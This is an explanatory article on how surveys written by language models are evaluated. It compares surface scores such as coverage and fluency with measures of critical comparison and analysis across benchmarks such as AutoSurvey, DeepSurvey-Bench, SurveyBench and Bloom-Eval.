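# Surface quality and scholarly substance in text written by language models

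## What should scholarly writing contribute, and how is generated text scored?

A literature review, or survey, organises, compares and assesses the published research on a topic. Newcomers use it to find their way into a field, and experienced researchers use it to see how far the field has got and what remains open. Since 2024, several research groups have built systems that write surveys with large language models, the programs behind chatbots. A typical system takes a topic, searches a database of papers, drafts an outline and fills in the sections, sometimes within minutes. The generated surveys read smoothly and look like those written by researchers. Judging whether they succeed as literature reviews requires knowing what a review should contribute.

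The advice to human authors predates these systems and is fairly consistent. *Analyzing the Past to Prepare for the Future* (Webster and Watson, 2002) recommends organising a review around concepts rather than author by author, and quotes the psychologist Daryl Bem on "mind-numbing lists of citations and findings that resemble a phone book". It also says that a review should identify critical knowledge gaps so that other researchers can close them. Torraco's 2005 guidelines and Snyder's 2019 guidelines are now standard references. *DeepSurvey-Bench* (Zhang, Mao and colleagues, 2026), which presents a test of generated surveys based partly on this guidance, cites Torraco for the requirement that a review define its core questions, and Snyder for in-depth comparison, evaluation and interpretation of the key studies. *Creating High-Impact Literature Reviews* (Elsbach and van Knippenberg) argues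 that a review rests on a representative description of the field, but that the new insight comes from critical analysis and synthesis. *Enhancing the impact of literature reviews* points out that a review can be systematic, comprehensive and free of errors without addressing anything of much importance.

A review can be good in two different ways. Surface quality covers the properties a reader can see without knowing the field, such as fluency, structure, relevance to the topic and breadth of coverage. Scholarly substance is what the text adds to a reader's understanding of the field. It consists mainly of critical comparison (setting methods or studies side by side and stating the strengths and weaknesses of each), critical analysis (explaining why methods or findings differ) and the identification of research gaps (specific questions the existing literature leaves unanswered).

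Coverage is somewhat hard to classify as either surface quality or substance. An outsider can see that a survey covers many topics, but only someone who knows the field will notice that an important line of work is missing. Coverage counts as surface quality here because a judge without a list of the field's papers mostly scores the visible breadth. Surface quality still matters, since nobody can use a review that is disorganized and off topic.

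### The same three studies, written up twice

The difference is easier to see in an example. The three studies below are invented, and so are their authors. Here is a paragraph that lists them:

> Text-message reminders have attracted growing attention as a low-cost way of reducing missed clinic appointments. Alder examined a city clinic that sent reminders one day ahead and found that missed appointments fell from 20 to 12 percent. Brandt investigated one-day reminders at a rural clinic, where the rate moved from 20 to 19 percent. Costa explored week-ahead reminders at another city clinic and reported a fall from 20 to 16 percent. Taken together, these studies highlight the potential of reminders, and future work should examine their use in more diverse settings.

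And here is one that compares them:

> A reminder sent one day ahead cut missed appointments by eight percentage points in Alder's city clinic but by only one point in Brandt's rural clinic. The message was the same, so the difference probably lies in why patients miss appointments. Only Brandt asked them, and most had no transport that day, a problem a reminder doesn't solve. Alder's larger effect is harder to interpret because the city patients weren't asked. Costa's reminders, also in a city but sent a week ahead, had half the effect of Alder's, perhaps because patients had time to forget again. An earlier reminder might help rural patients by giving them time to find a lift, but no study has tested this.

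Both paragraphs are grammatical, stay on topic and cover all three studies. A reader who knows nothing about clinics might well prefer the list because it is tidier. The list's last sentence is phrased as a research gap, but "more diverse settings" is too vague for a researcher to act on. The comparing paragraph ends with an experiment that someone could run, testing week-ahead reminders at a rural clinic. Webster and Watson recommend finding such gaps with a matrix that has articles in rows and concepts in columns. With columns for place and timing, the matrix would show that none of the three studies tested this combination.

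Unlike the list, the comparing paragraph offers an explanation that could be wrong, since Brandt's clinic may differ from Alder's in some way other than distance. Telling a good explanation from a merely plausible one takes some knowledge of the field, so substance is harder to score than polish.

### How evaluators put a number on a survey

The oldest automatic scores are reference-based, meaning they compare the generated text with a human-written text on the same topic. ROUGE, introduced in 2004 for automatic summaries, mainly measures how much of the human text's wording appears in the generated text. BLEU, from machine translation, measures how much of the generated text's wording appears in the human text, and penalizes output that is too short. Both count shared words and short sequences of words. Suppose the human sentence is "reminders reduced missed appointments in cities" and the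 generated one ends in "villages" instead. Five of the six words and four of the five adjacent pairs match, even though the claim has changed. Pedinotti and Santus (2026), in *STRUCTSURVEY*, still use ROUGE because it is stable and reproducible, but acknowledge that it does not capture global structure or deep semantics.

Other reference-based scores compare content rather than wording. In *SurveyGen*, Bao, Nayeem and colleagues (2025) measure key point recall, the share of the human survey's main points that the generated one also makes. In *SurGE*, Su, Xie and colleagues (2026) compare the reference lists. If the human survey cites 100 papers and the generated survey cites 20 of them, its recall is 20 percent. Low recall doesn't necessarily mean the selection is bad, because human authors also leave out relevant papers. In *InsightRAG*, Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) showed experts 100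 papers that their survey-writing system had found but the human surveys had not cited. The experts accepted 90 of them as valid related work.

Citation recall and citation precision measure how well the cited papers support a survey's claims, and neither requires a human-written survey for comparison. In *AutoSurvey*, an early survey-writing system, Wang, Guo and colleagues (2024) extract the claims from a survey and use a language model to decide whether the papers cited for each claim support it. Recall is the share of claims that are supported. Precision is the share of individual citations that contribute support. A citation counts towards precision if the claim's cited papers together support it and the individual paper is either sufficient or necessary for that support. If a claim has three citations, and the first paper is sufficient while the other two contribute nothing, the claim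 counts fully towards recall but only one of its three citations counts towards precision.

These scores catch a serious fault. Wang and colleagues checked 100 unsupported claims by hand and found that 51 extended a paper's conclusion beyond what the paper supported, 39 cited a paper that did not fit the claim and 10 rested on a misreading of the paper. But the scores measure little of a text's substance and may even penalize it. Every sentence about a single study in the listing paragraph above would pass. The sentence on why patients stay away could easily fail, because the reviewer inferred it from several studies, none of which states it.

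An LLM judge is a language model that scores a text or chooses the better of two. It usually receives the survey and a rubric, a written list of criteria that describes what earns each score from 1 to 5, and returns one number per criterion. Some evaluators also give it a human-written survey for comparison; *SurveyBench* (Sun, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) uses LLM judges both with and without one. LLM judges are cheap and quick and can in principle score anything a rubric describes, including critical comparison, but they have their own biases.

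Scores from 1 to 5 are hard to apply consistently, and many evaluators prefer to collect votes between pairs. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *LitReview Arena*, show an expert two anonymous drafts on the same topic, in random order, and the expert picks one or votes "tie" or "both bad". A large set of such votes can then yield an Elo rating for each system, by a method that comes from chess. The difference between two ratings gives the expected win rate. If system A has rating R_A and system B has rating R_B, the expected win rate of A against B is

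E_A = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) / 400))

Two systems with equal ratings are each expected to win 50 percent of their comparisons. A system that leads by 100 points is expected to win 64 percent, by 200 points 76 percent, and by 400 points 91 percent. Only the differences between ratings matter, so adding 500 points to every system's rating would not change these percentages.

In the chess version, ratings change after each match. The winner gains more for an unexpected win than for an expected one, and the loser drops by the same amount. *ReviewerToo* (2025), in which an LLM judge compared peer reviews, uses a similar update. Zhao and colleagues instead fit a Bradley–Terry model, which finds the ratings that make all the recorded votes most likely, so the order of the votes has no effect. Both methods give relative ratings, so a system can rank first and still write poor surveys if its rivals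 write worse ones. This is one reason to keep "both bad" as a voting option.

Evaluators often use two statistics to compare one set of scores with another. Rank correlation, usually Spearman's ρ, measures how similarly two sets of scores order the same items, on a scale from −1 to 1. Cohen's kappa measures how much two raters agree beyond chance, with 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance level. The correction for chance matters because two raters who each accept 90 percent of papers at random will agree on 82 percent of them. Su and colleagues had pairs of annotators mark candidate surveys as usable or not, and report a kappa of 0.79 over 250 cases, which is substantial agreement.

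### AutoSurvey and the three usual criteria

AutoSurvey shows how these methods work together, and much of the later evaluation follows its pattern. The system retrieves 1,200 papers on a topic from a database of 530,000 in computer science, drafts an outline from their abstracts, writes the subsections in parallel with 60 papers for each, and then smooths the joins. Wang and colleagues used Claude 3 Haiku as the writer, a small and cheap model even in 2024. The judges were GPT-4, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3 Haiku again. They scored surveys on 20 topics for coverage, structure and relevance, each from 1 to 5, alongside human surveys and the output of a simpler system that received the same number of papers but had no outline. For the longest surveys, of about 64,000 tokens (word fragments), the results were these:

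| | Coverage | Structure | Relevance | Citation recall | Citation precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human surveys | 5.00 | 4.66 | 5.00 | 86% | 78% |
| AutoSurvey | 4.73 | 4.33 | 4.86 | 82% | 77% |
| Simpler system | 4.40 | 3.66 | 4.66 | 69% | 62% |

AutoSurvey scored within about a third of a point of the human authors on every criterion. At the shortest length, 8,000 tokens, it scored higher than they did on coverage and structure. Wang and colleagues concluded that the system matches human performance in content and citation quality.

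That conclusion depends heavily on the rubric. A survey scores 5 for coverage if it deals with all key and peripheral topics in detail, 5 for structure if the order is logical and the transitions are smooth, and 5 for relevance if it never leaves the topic. None of the fifteen score descriptions includes comparing studies, explaining a disagreement or naming an open question. Scores also cluster near the top of the scale, and even the simpler system never scored below 4.66 for relevance.

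The check against human experts has the same limit. Experts compared generated surveys in pairs and ranked 20 of them, and the combined judges' ranking correlated with theirs at 0.54. With 20 surveys, that estimate is imprecise (a standard approximation puts the true value between about 0.1 and 0.8). More importantly, the experts used the same criteria as the judges, so the correlation is evidence of how well the models apply the rubric, not of whether the rubric is good. AutoSurvey also writes two candidate surveys and keeps the one its LLM judges prefer, so the same method selected and graded the output. Su and colleagues object to this kind of evaluation in general as self-validation that favours the design of the system being tested.

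Wang and colleagues did include one test of content, in which a Claude model answered 50 multiple-choice questions, mostly of the type "which paper proposed this method?". It answered 58 percent correctly with no material, 65 percent with the simpler system's survey and 68 percent with AutoSurvey's. The three-point difference between the two surveys is too small to distinguish from the variation between runs.

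Later studies of AutoSurvey found worse results. Zhang and colleagues measured citation recall of 51 to 54 percent with GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and DeepSeek-V3 as the writing models, and Lin and colleagues measured 28 percent on ten computer-science topics. Differences in topics, writing models and checking procedure may account for much of the drop, so the results are not directly comparable. Lin and colleagues also found that AutoSurvey retrieved only about 6 percent of the papers that human surveys on their topics cite. That is hard to reconcile with its coverage score of 4.73 out of 5, unless the judges were mostly rewarding breadth visible on the page.

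Evaluators nonetheless kept using the three criteria. Sun and colleagues score outlines on coverage, relevance and structure, and Zhang and colleagues use all three in the surface half of their test and add fluency. Some evaluators also score substance. Sun and colleagues score depth, and Bao and colleagues had human raters, but not their LLM judge, score critical analysis. But in October 2026 Lin and colleagues still used the original three, with much stronger judges (GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro). On those criteria InsightRAG scored about the same as a plain language model, although its citation recall was 86 percent and the plain model's was 44 percent.

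## How large is the gap when both kinds of quality are scored?

The three usual criteria leave out comparison and critical analysis. Zhang and colleagues built DeepSurvey-Bench to score those as well. The benchmark uses the same judges to score both kinds of quality in the same generated surveys, so it measures the gap more directly than two separate studies could.

The benchmark starts from a collection of literature surveys written by humans. Zhang and colleagues retrieved 1,367 records and removed 242 duplicates. GPT-4o then removed 598 papers that only looked like literature reviews, such as questionnaire studies with "survey" in the title. Of the remaining 527, 446 had a readable full text. Annotators scored each of these from 1 to 5 on seven criteria and kept only those that averaged at least 4.

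The seven criteria measure what Zhang and colleagues call "academic value", which is close to scholarly substance but somewhat broader. They group the criteria into three dimensions. Informational value covers how clearly the survey states its objective, how it classifies methods and describes their development, and how it treats datasets and evaluation metrics. Scholarly communication value covers in-depth comparison and critical analysis. Research guidance value covers research gaps and future work.

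The score descriptions for comparison and critical analysis are fairly demanding. A survey that mainly lists the features of different methods gets a 2 for comparison, so the listing paragraph about appointment reminders would probably get at most a 2. A survey gets a 3 if it mentions strengths and weaknesses in a fragmented or superficial way, and a 5 if it compares methods systematically along several meaningful dimensions. For critical analysis, a survey gets a 3 for basic comments that remain mostly descriptive, and a 5 for explaining the mechanisms, trade-offs and causes behind the differences between methods.

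AutoSurvey, SurveyX and SurveyForge wrote the surveys. SurveyX adds online retrieval and a polishing pass, and SurveyForge models its outlines on those of human surveys. Each system ran on three models from 2024 (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and DeepSeek-V3), making nine combinations. A panel of GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro Preview and Claude Sonnet 4 judged the surveys. Human raters who applied the same rubric to a sample agreed closely with the panel.

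### From half a point to more than a point

Surveys generated by AutoSurvey on GPT-4o scored 4.54 for coverage, 4.28 for structure, 4.16 for relevance and 4.14 for fluency. Their average across these four criteria was 4.28, which is 0.53 below the human surveys' 4.81. The same generated surveys scored 3.25 for comparison and 3.37 for critical analysis. Their average on these two was 3.31, which is 1.32 below the human surveys' 4.63, a gap about two and a half times as large.

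The other combinations follow the same pattern. Averaged over all nine, the scores are:

| Criterion | Generated | Human | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 4.44 | 4.85 | 0.41 |
| Structure | 4.28 | 4.80 | 0.52 |
| Relevance | 4.23 | 4.83 | 0.60 |
| Fluency | 4.12 | 4.75 | 0.63 |
| Clarity of objective | 3.56 | 4.58 | 1.02 |
| Classification and development of methods | 3.72 | 4.74 | 1.02 |
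| Datasets and metrics | 3.30 | 4.70 | 1.40 |
| In-depth comparison | 3.33 | 4.56 | 1.23 |
| Critical analysis | 3.46 | 4.70 | 1.24 |
| Research gaps | 3.77 | 4.82 | 1.05 |
| Future work | 3.94 | 4.60 | 0.66 |

The average shortfall is 0.54 on the first four criteria and 1.09 on the other seven. The panel scored the outlines separately on three criteria, with an average shortfall of 0.73.

The gap varies widely by criterion. Generated surveys come within 0.66 points of human ones on future work, closer than on outlines. They do much worse on comparison and critical analysis, and they score lowest on datasets and metrics, just below comparison. The datasets and metrics criterion rewards details such as a dataset's size and how its authors labelled it, so it partly measures coverage of specific facts.

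The high future-work scores probably make the systems look better than they are. A survey gets a 4 if it names several future directions, even if it says little about why they matter. None of the score descriptions requires the judge to check whether someone has already done the proposed work. A model can suggest plausible directions for almost any field, whereas comparing studies requires correct facts about at least two of them.

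*STRUCTSURVEY* has a more controlled example of the same unevenness. Pedinotti and Santus compared two survey-writing systems that ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and differed only in retrieval. One received the abstracts of relevant papers. The other could also request a graph of the methods, tasks and datasets mentioned in them, sorted into categories. An LLM judge gave the system with the graph higher scores for logical structure, depth and synthesis, but not for critical analysis.

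The systems differ less from each other than from the human surveys. SurveyX on GPT-4o had the best comparison score among the systems, 3.62, and SurveyForge on GPT-4o had the best critical-analysis score, 3.63. Both are about a point below the human scores. SurveyX took 44 to 48 minutes per survey, while the other two systems took 5 to 14. These results don't show how large the gap would be with the models of late 2026.

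### How the choice of human surveys inflates the gap

The annotators admitted a human survey only if it averaged at least 4 on the seven criteria of academic value, and more than half of the 446 candidates missed that threshold. The panel then scored the admitted surveys on the same seven criteria. This selection partly explains the high human average of 4.67, which doesn't describe a typical published survey.

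The best generated surveys, from SurveyX on GPT-4o, average 3.83 over the seven criteria according to the panel and 3.75 according to the human raters. That is about a point below the admitted human surveys but only about a fifth of a point below the bar for admission. If many of the rejected human surveys averaged between 3.5 and 4, the best system is roughly level with a large share of published surveys. Scoring the rejected surveys with the same panel would show whether they did.

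Selection also raises the human scores for substance more than those for surface quality, because fluency and relevance played no direct part in admission. Some of the growth from 0.53 to 1.32 must come from this, but it is hard to say how much.

Selection is a poor explanation for the differences within academic value, though. Admission depended on the average of all seven criteria, so it should have raised the human scores on each by roughly similar amounts. Yet the shortfall on comparison is nearly twice that on future work. So even a reader who doubts the overall size of the gap has reason to believe that comparison and analysis are weak spots.

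Fluency has the largest shortfall of the four content criteria, which is odd because language models rarely make grammatical mistakes. The judges may prefer the published surveys overall, which would raise the human scores on every line of the table. In that case, a better estimate of the gap in substance would be the average shortfall on academic value (1.09 points) minus the average shortfall on content quality, which leaves 0.55 points, though selection inflates that figure too.

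Absolute scores are also unstable. SurveyX on GPT-4o scored 3.05 for structure in the January 2026 version of the benchmark and scores 4.41 in the current version, although the system, writing model and criterion have the same names in both. That 1.36-point change is larger than the gap under discussion, so differences between scores from one panel deserve more trust than any single score.

Zhang and colleagues checked whether high scores for academic value merely reward confident phrasing. They drew ten claims from each of 40 high-scoring generated surveys and had three people compare the claims with the cited papers. Of the 400 claims, 376 were correct, and the cited papers directly supported 364 (91 percent). This is reassuring about the high-scoring surveys, but the check included no low-scoring ones, so it can't show that the score rises with the quality of the evidence. The support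 rate is also well above the automatic citation recall of 51 to 55 percent for the nine combinations. Choosing only high-scoring surveys may explain part of that difference, and the automatic check may be too strict.

### Do surface scores predict substance?

If polished surveys were usually also the substantial ones, evaluators could keep using the cheap surface scores. Zhang and colleagues tested this on 40 generated surveys by correlating each group of surface scores with overall academic value:

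| Surface score | Pearson correlation | Spearman correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Content quality | 0.36 | 0.35 |
| Outline quality | 0.24 | 0.22 |
| Reference quality | 0.20 | 0.18 |

Pearson's correlation measures how closely two sets of scores follow a straight line, and its square gives the share of the variation in one that the other accounts for. The strongest of the three correlations is 0.36, so content quality accounts for only 13 percent of the variation in academic value. Three earlier benchmarks, which score mostly surface quality, produced rankings that agreed only moderately with the new benchmark's, with rank correlations of 0.40 to 0.48.

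With 40 surveys these estimates are rough. The usual approximation puts the true value for content quality anywhere between 0.05 and 0.60.

A narrow range of scores also lowers a correlation. Height predicts weight well across all adults and badly among people who are all between 170 and 172 centimetres tall. The generated surveys resemble the second group. The average content scores of the nine combinations all lie between 4.17 and 4.39. Across those nine averages, content quality and academic value correlate at about 0.59. Adding the human surveys as a tenth point, high on both, raises the correlation to 0.95. (Averages correlate more strongly than individual surveys because noise cancels out, so the 0.59 isn't comparable with the 0.36. The jump to 0.95 is what matters here.)

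Surface scores separate surveys of very different quality, but they are little help in judging which of several decent generated surveys has more substance. Developers usually need to make that second kind of comparison when choosing between two versions of a system.

### Other tests of the same gap

Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *SurveyEval*, scored a more varied set of seven systems on 38 topics, 20 in computer science and 18 in six other sciences. The set included general chatbots such as Kimi and GLM, tools for writing papers, and dedicated survey systems. The LLM judge saw a human survey on the same topic as an anchor, which should make it less generous towards vague text. These are the averages over the seven systems:

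| Criterion | Computer science | Six other sciences |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 4.38 | 4.36 |
| Coverage | 3.64 | 3.94 |
| Synthesis | 3.30 | 3.44 |
| Critical analysis | 3.40 | 3.21 |
| Originality | 2.39 | 2.63 |

The size of the gap depends a lot on which surface criterion one picks. Relevance scores are about a point higher than critical analysis scores, as one would expect from DeepSurvey-Bench. In computer science, however, coverage scores are only 0.24 points higher than those for critical analysis, and Kimi and SurveyX scored higher for analysis than for coverage.

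The two best systems, SurveyGo and ScienceOne, scored 4.00 to 4.44 for critical analysis, higher than any combination in DeepSurvey-Bench. But the judge scored no human-written surveys, so it's unclear how much room for improvement remains. Zhao and colleagues also don't name the judge or the versions of the models they tested, and ScienceOne, which ranked first, comes from an institute where some of them work. SurveyX scored 2.61 for coverage here and 4.38 on GPT-4o in DeepSurvey-Bench, which again shows how little absolute scores transfer between benchmarks.

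As expected, the wider range of systems raises the correlations. In computer science, coverage scores range from 2.45 to 4.90 and correlate with critical analysis scores at 0.92 across the seven systems. In the other sciences, the correlation is 0.91. Part of the correlation may come from a halo effect, in which a judge's favorable overall view of a survey raises its scores on every criterion.

#### Outlines and content

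Guo, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *SurveyLens*, found that the systems with the best outlines are often not the ones with the best content. They gave 11 systems 100 topics from ten disciplines and scored outlines, content and references separately, with a rubric for each discipline. Seven were survey-writing systems, all running on Qwen3-30B-A3B, a fairly small model that also served as the judge. The others were two flagship models, Qwen3-Max and Gemini 3 Pro, and the deep research agents from the same two companies. A deep research agent is a product that searches the web over many steps and then writes a report. Six of the systems scored as follows:

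| System | Outline | Content |
|---|---|---|
| SurveyForge | 4.48 | 3.95 |
| AutoSurvey | 4.11 | 3.67 |
| Qwen3-Max | 2.03 | 4.30 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2.30 | 3.73 |
| Qwen Deep Research | 2.78 | 4.30 |
| Gemini Deep Research | 4.24 | 4.31 |

SurveyForge's outlines scored more than two points above those of the flagship models even though it runs on a smaller model, so the advantage must come from how it plans a survey. The other systems' content advantage is harder to interpret because they also run on stronger models. Gemini's deep research agent scored 0.58 points above the plain model for content, while Qwen's scored the same as Qwen3-Max.

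The agents may also have borrowed some of their content. In 85 of 99 cases, Gemini Deep Research drew on the human survey that Guo and colleagues had set aside for comparison. The other 14 surveys it wrote scored about the same for content (4.32), which suggests that borrowing doesn't explain the result, though the sample is small.

The more serious problem is that the judge's content scores agree only weakly with those of human experts and a second judge. Seven computer-science researchers compared pairs of surveys, and the judge's content ranking correlated with theirs at only 0.10, compared with 0.77 for outlines. When a second judge, Gemini 3 Pro, rescored four of the systems, its rankings correlated with the first judge's at 0.34 for content and 0.88 for outlines. The visible structure of the surveys may also have swayed the experts' judgments of content, since their preferences on content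 matched their preferences on outlines in 69 percent of cases but matched those on references in only 56 percent. The trade-off is therefore well supported for outlines, but the evidence for content is weak.

The content score here also mixes different kinds of quality. Its five criteria include synthesis and critical insight as well as relevance, structure and clarity of writing, so a fluent survey with little analysis could still score well.

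Human surveys had a clear lead on references, where they averaged 3.13, against 2.43 for deep research agents, 2.24 for survey-writing systems and 1.24 for the plain models, but not on outlines or content. This conflicts with DeepSurvey-Bench, where human surveys led on everything. Guo and colleagues chose their human surveys by citation counts and didn't require a minimum rubric score, so selection may have inflated the human scores in DeepSurvey-Bench, which would explain the conflict. A judge that cannot recognise good content would also explain it, and is the likelier explanation given the low agreement with experts.

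Reading the surveys side by side shows differences that the scores don't capture. The human survey on training data for detecting abusive language has a 259-word introduction that cites specific laws, workshops and participation figures. AutoSurvey's introduction on the same topic is 7,001 words long, with eight subsections that mostly repeat the same general claims about the topic's importance. Another system, SciSage, cites correct facts in its paragraphs on this topic, but its outline is a generic template that leaves out six of the human survey's seven main contributions, including the annotator guidelines and best-practice recommendations.

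#### Specific detail in newer systems

*MiroEval* (Ye, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested the most recent systems in this group of studies. The 13 deep research systems, tested in March 2026, include OpenAI Deep Research and systems based on Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Kimi K2.5. The 70 text-only tasks are practical research questions in fields such as finance and technology, and few call for a literature review. GPT-5.1 scored the reports, and the results are on a scale from 0 to 100.

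Every system scored lower for specificity than for coverage. The difference ranges from 8.7 points for Kimi to 16.2 for Grok and averages 12. OpenAI Deep Research, for example, scored 78.2 for coverage and 69.1 for specificity. Ye and colleagues conclude that current systems find the relevant topics but struggle to supply detailed evidence on them. This result resembles the low score for datasets and metrics in DeepSurvey-Bench, which tested models more than a year older.

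It's less clear what the specificity score measures. As the method is described, the judge always scores coverage, insight, instruction-following and clarity, then adds one to three criteria of expertise written for the task. The reported specificity score appears to be the average of these added criteria. They may be stricter than a general criterion such as coverage, so some of the 12 points could come from the rubric. This is hard to rule out without human reports for comparison.

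The insight score in *MiroEval*, its closest measure of critical analysis, gives a more favourable picture of the newer systems. The weaker ones still score clearly lower on insight than on coverage, with Grok at 56.3 and 67.3 respectively. The stronger ones score nearly the same on both. MiroThinker-H1 scored 80.6 for coverage and 80.3 for insight, Kimi 80.4 and 79.8, and Gemini 77.4 and 76.6. MiroThinker-H1, which ranked first overall, comes from the company that built the benchmark. Using Gemini models as judges instead raised the overall scores of six systems by 13 to 17 points without changing their order, so a score of 80 means little by itself.

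A high insight score doesn't mean the insights are true. Kimi had the second-highest score for insight, but a separate agent that checked 5,553 claims from Kimi's reports marked 595 as wrong and could not verify another 1,256, which together make up a third of the total.

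## What happens when the content is tested instead of rated?

Almost all the scores so far are ratings, in which a judge reads a survey and picks a number. In a test, the evaluator first writes down something that a good survey on the topic should contain, such as the answer to a question. The evaluator then gives credit only if the generated survey contains it, however fluent the writing is.

Generated surveys do much worse on tests than on ratings. But the tests take their required content from a human survey, so a low score may mean either that the generated survey lacks substance or only that it covers different material.

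### How SurveyBench turns a survey into a quiz

Sun and colleagues released SurveyBench in October 2025. (*SurveyForge* has a separate benchmark with the same name.) It covers 20 computer-science topics, each paired with a survey written by people. Four systems wrote surveys on them: AutoSurvey and SurveyForge, both running on GPT-4o, LLM×MapReduce-V2, running on a Gemini Flash Thinking model, and OpenAI Deep Research. LLM×MapReduce-V2 condenses its sources in stages so it can handle very long inputs.

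The topic-specific questions come from the technical sections of human surveys. A program selects paragraphs that are long enough, consist of complete sentences and contain key terms. A language model then writes a question that can be answered from the paragraph alone, along with a reference answer. The program keeps the pair only if the answer has at least two substantive sentences and a concrete detail, such as a number, a named method or a causal link. If the human survey contained the comparing paragraph about appointment reminders, the model might write a question about why one-day reminders helped so little at the rural clinic. The reference answer would be that most patients there had no transport.

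The next step is to look for the answer using only the generated survey. GPT-4o-mini reads the survey's headings and picks the relevant sections, and a similarity search adds individual paragraphs. A language model answers from these passages and lists the ones it used. If they don't contain enough information, it has to return a fixed sentence saying so. Finally, an LLM judge compares the answer with the reference answer and scores it from 0 to 10.

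An answer scores zero if the judge finds that the passages don't support it, even if it sounds right. The answering model already knows a lot about most topics, so without this rule a survey could get credit for the model's own knowledge. For example, the model could guess that rural patients lack transport even if the survey only lists percentages.

Some of the questions are probably weak. When the program runs short of good paragraphs, it lowers its quality threshold from 0.7 to as little as 0.3, and as a last resort it accepts questions from any paragraph with minimal checks. The search step can also miss a passage that contains the answer, so the survey scores lower than it should.

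### Three scores for the same surveys

SurveyBench also includes ordinary ratings, once with a human survey for comparison and once without. One of the rated criteria is depth, which covers meaningful analysis and synthesis, so it is close to scholarly substance. The table sets the depth ratings beside the quiz scores:

| System | Depth, no reference (1–5) | Depth, human survey shown (1–5) | Topic-specific questions (0–10) |
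|---|---|---|---|
| AutoSurvey | 5.00 | 3.72 | 1.58 |
| SurveyForge | 5.00 | 3.72 | 1.48 |
| LLM×MapReduce-V2 | 5.00 | 4.05 | 3.19 |
| OpenAI Deep Research | 4.97 | 4.40 | 1.97 |
| Human surveys | 5.00 | 5 by definition | 10 by definition |

An LLM judge gave AutoSurvey's surveys a perfect score for depth when it had no reference to compare them with, but 3.72 when it was shown a human-written survey on the same topic. When a model had to find specific answers in AutoSurvey's surveys, they earned 1.58 points out of 10.

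The ratings without a reference are close to useless. Nearly every score is 5, and the human-written surveys had the lowest average for content, at 4.94, compared with 4.97 for OpenAI Deep Research and 5.00 for the other three systems. When the judge scored chapters separately, the human average fell to 4.67, while the systems scored between 4.81 and 4.98. The human-written surveys' lowest chapter score was 4.38, for fluency. On outlines, they beat only OpenAI Deep Research.

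The drop to 3.72 is more informative, but part of it comes from the set-up. The prompt presents the human survey as the standard to meet, and Sun and colleagues fixed its score at 5, so a generated survey could match it but not beat it. Their headline figure, that generated surveys score 21 percent below human ones, matches the average shortfall for outlines, while the average for content is 17 percent.

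The quiz also changes the ranking. OpenAI Deep Research has the best depth rating, but LLM×MapReduce-V2 answers more of the specific questions. Its surveys are the longest of the four systems' and contain about eleven tables each, twice as many as the human surveys. A longer survey with more tables is more likely to contain any particular detail.

#### Which questions the surveys could not answer

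Even OpenAI Deep Research's survey could not answer a question about what strategies exist for turning instructions into multilingual resources and how they differ. Sun and colleagues attribute this to the survey's tendency to stay at an overview level. Another question was how the tiles and pixels of a rendered image relate to CUDA, Nvidia's platform for programming graphics chips. The expected answer is that the chip handles blocks of threads much as the renderer handles tiles of pixels. The generated surveys almost never drew such connections.

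The first question is a fair test of critical comparison, at least if the strategies matter to the topic. The second is more doubtful because, although the analogy is helpful, another expert could write a good survey without thinking of it.

SurveyBench's second set of questions consists of 22 templates that fit any topic, such as a request for a rigorous definition or for the main stages in the field's history, so it doesn't depend on what one author chose to include. Sun and colleagues have a model answer each question once from the human survey and once from the generated one, and a judge picks the better answer. OpenAI Deep Research won more than half of these comparisons in six of the seven categories, including 78 percent for history and 68 percent for algorithms. The exception was performance metrics, where it won 47 percent. AutoSurvey did worse, winning only 25 percent of the comparisons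 on how the field classifies its techniques.

The same surveys by OpenAI Deep Research often beat the human ones on general questions but scored about 2 out of 10 on specific ones. They are good enough to explain what a field is about, but they lack most of the detail in the human surveys. These results don't show how much of that detail a reader would miss.

All four systems won more than half of the comparisons on future directions. Generated surveys almost always include a section on future work, which human authors sometimes leave out. One of the templates checks only whether the survey makes clear predictions about future research, and a standard closing section can satisfy that.

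### Matching experts' critical judgements

Questions about details measure critical analysis only indirectly. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Bloom-Eval*, test it more directly by checking whether a generated survey makes the same criticisms as an expert survey. Their benchmark, presented at the computational linguistics conference ACL, follows Bloom's taxonomy, which teachers use to sort learning goals into six levels. They tested AutoSurvey, SurveyForge, LLM×MapReduce-V2 and SurveyX at their default settings on 20 topics, half of them outside computer science. GPT-5-mini did most of the extracting, matching and scoring. The table gives one of the measures at each level:

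| Level | Example of a measure | Four systems | Human survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | Factual claims shared with the expert survey (F1) | 0.06–0.09 | 1 by definition |
| Comprehension | Outline topics shared with the expert survey (F1) | 0.40–0.61 | 1 by definition |
| Application | Citations in the text match the bibliography | 0.95–1.00 | 0.99 |
| Analysis | Outline without repeated sections | 0.75–0.84 | 0.89 |
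| Evaluation | Critical judgements shared with the expert survey (F1) | 0.08–0.13 | 1 by definition |
| Creation | Quality of the research outlook (GRADE) | 0.47–0.56 | 0.5 by definition |

The formatting scores are nearly perfect, but the overlap in critical judgements is very low. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the systems handle formatting well but almost completely lack the kind of critical judgement experts show.

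#### What an F1 of 0.13 means

F1 combines two shares. Precision is the share of the generated survey's items that match something in the expert survey. Recall is the share of the expert survey's items that the generated survey also has. The formula is

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

and the result is low whenever either share is low. Suppose an expert survey makes 20 critical judgements about existing work, and a generated survey makes 100, of which 8 match 8 of the expert's. Precision is 0.08, recall is 0.40, and F1 is 0.13.

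The actual results are similar, with recall between 0.35 and 0.45 for the four systems and precision between 0.04 and 0.09. The generated surveys contain more than a third of the experts' criticisms, which is hard to reconcile with an almost complete lack of critical judgement. F1 is low mostly because the surveys also make many criticisms that the experts did not. Some of these may be wrong or trivial, and others may be sound points that the experts left out, but the score counts them all the same way.

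If each criticism can match only one other, the figures imply that the generated surveys make roughly four to ten times as many critical statements as the expert ones. Length can't explain this for SurveyForge and SurveyX, whose surveys are slightly shorter than the human ones. They may attach a stock limitation, such as heavy computation, to almost every method they mention. That would also make the recall less impressive, because a vague complaint about computation could match several precise ones.

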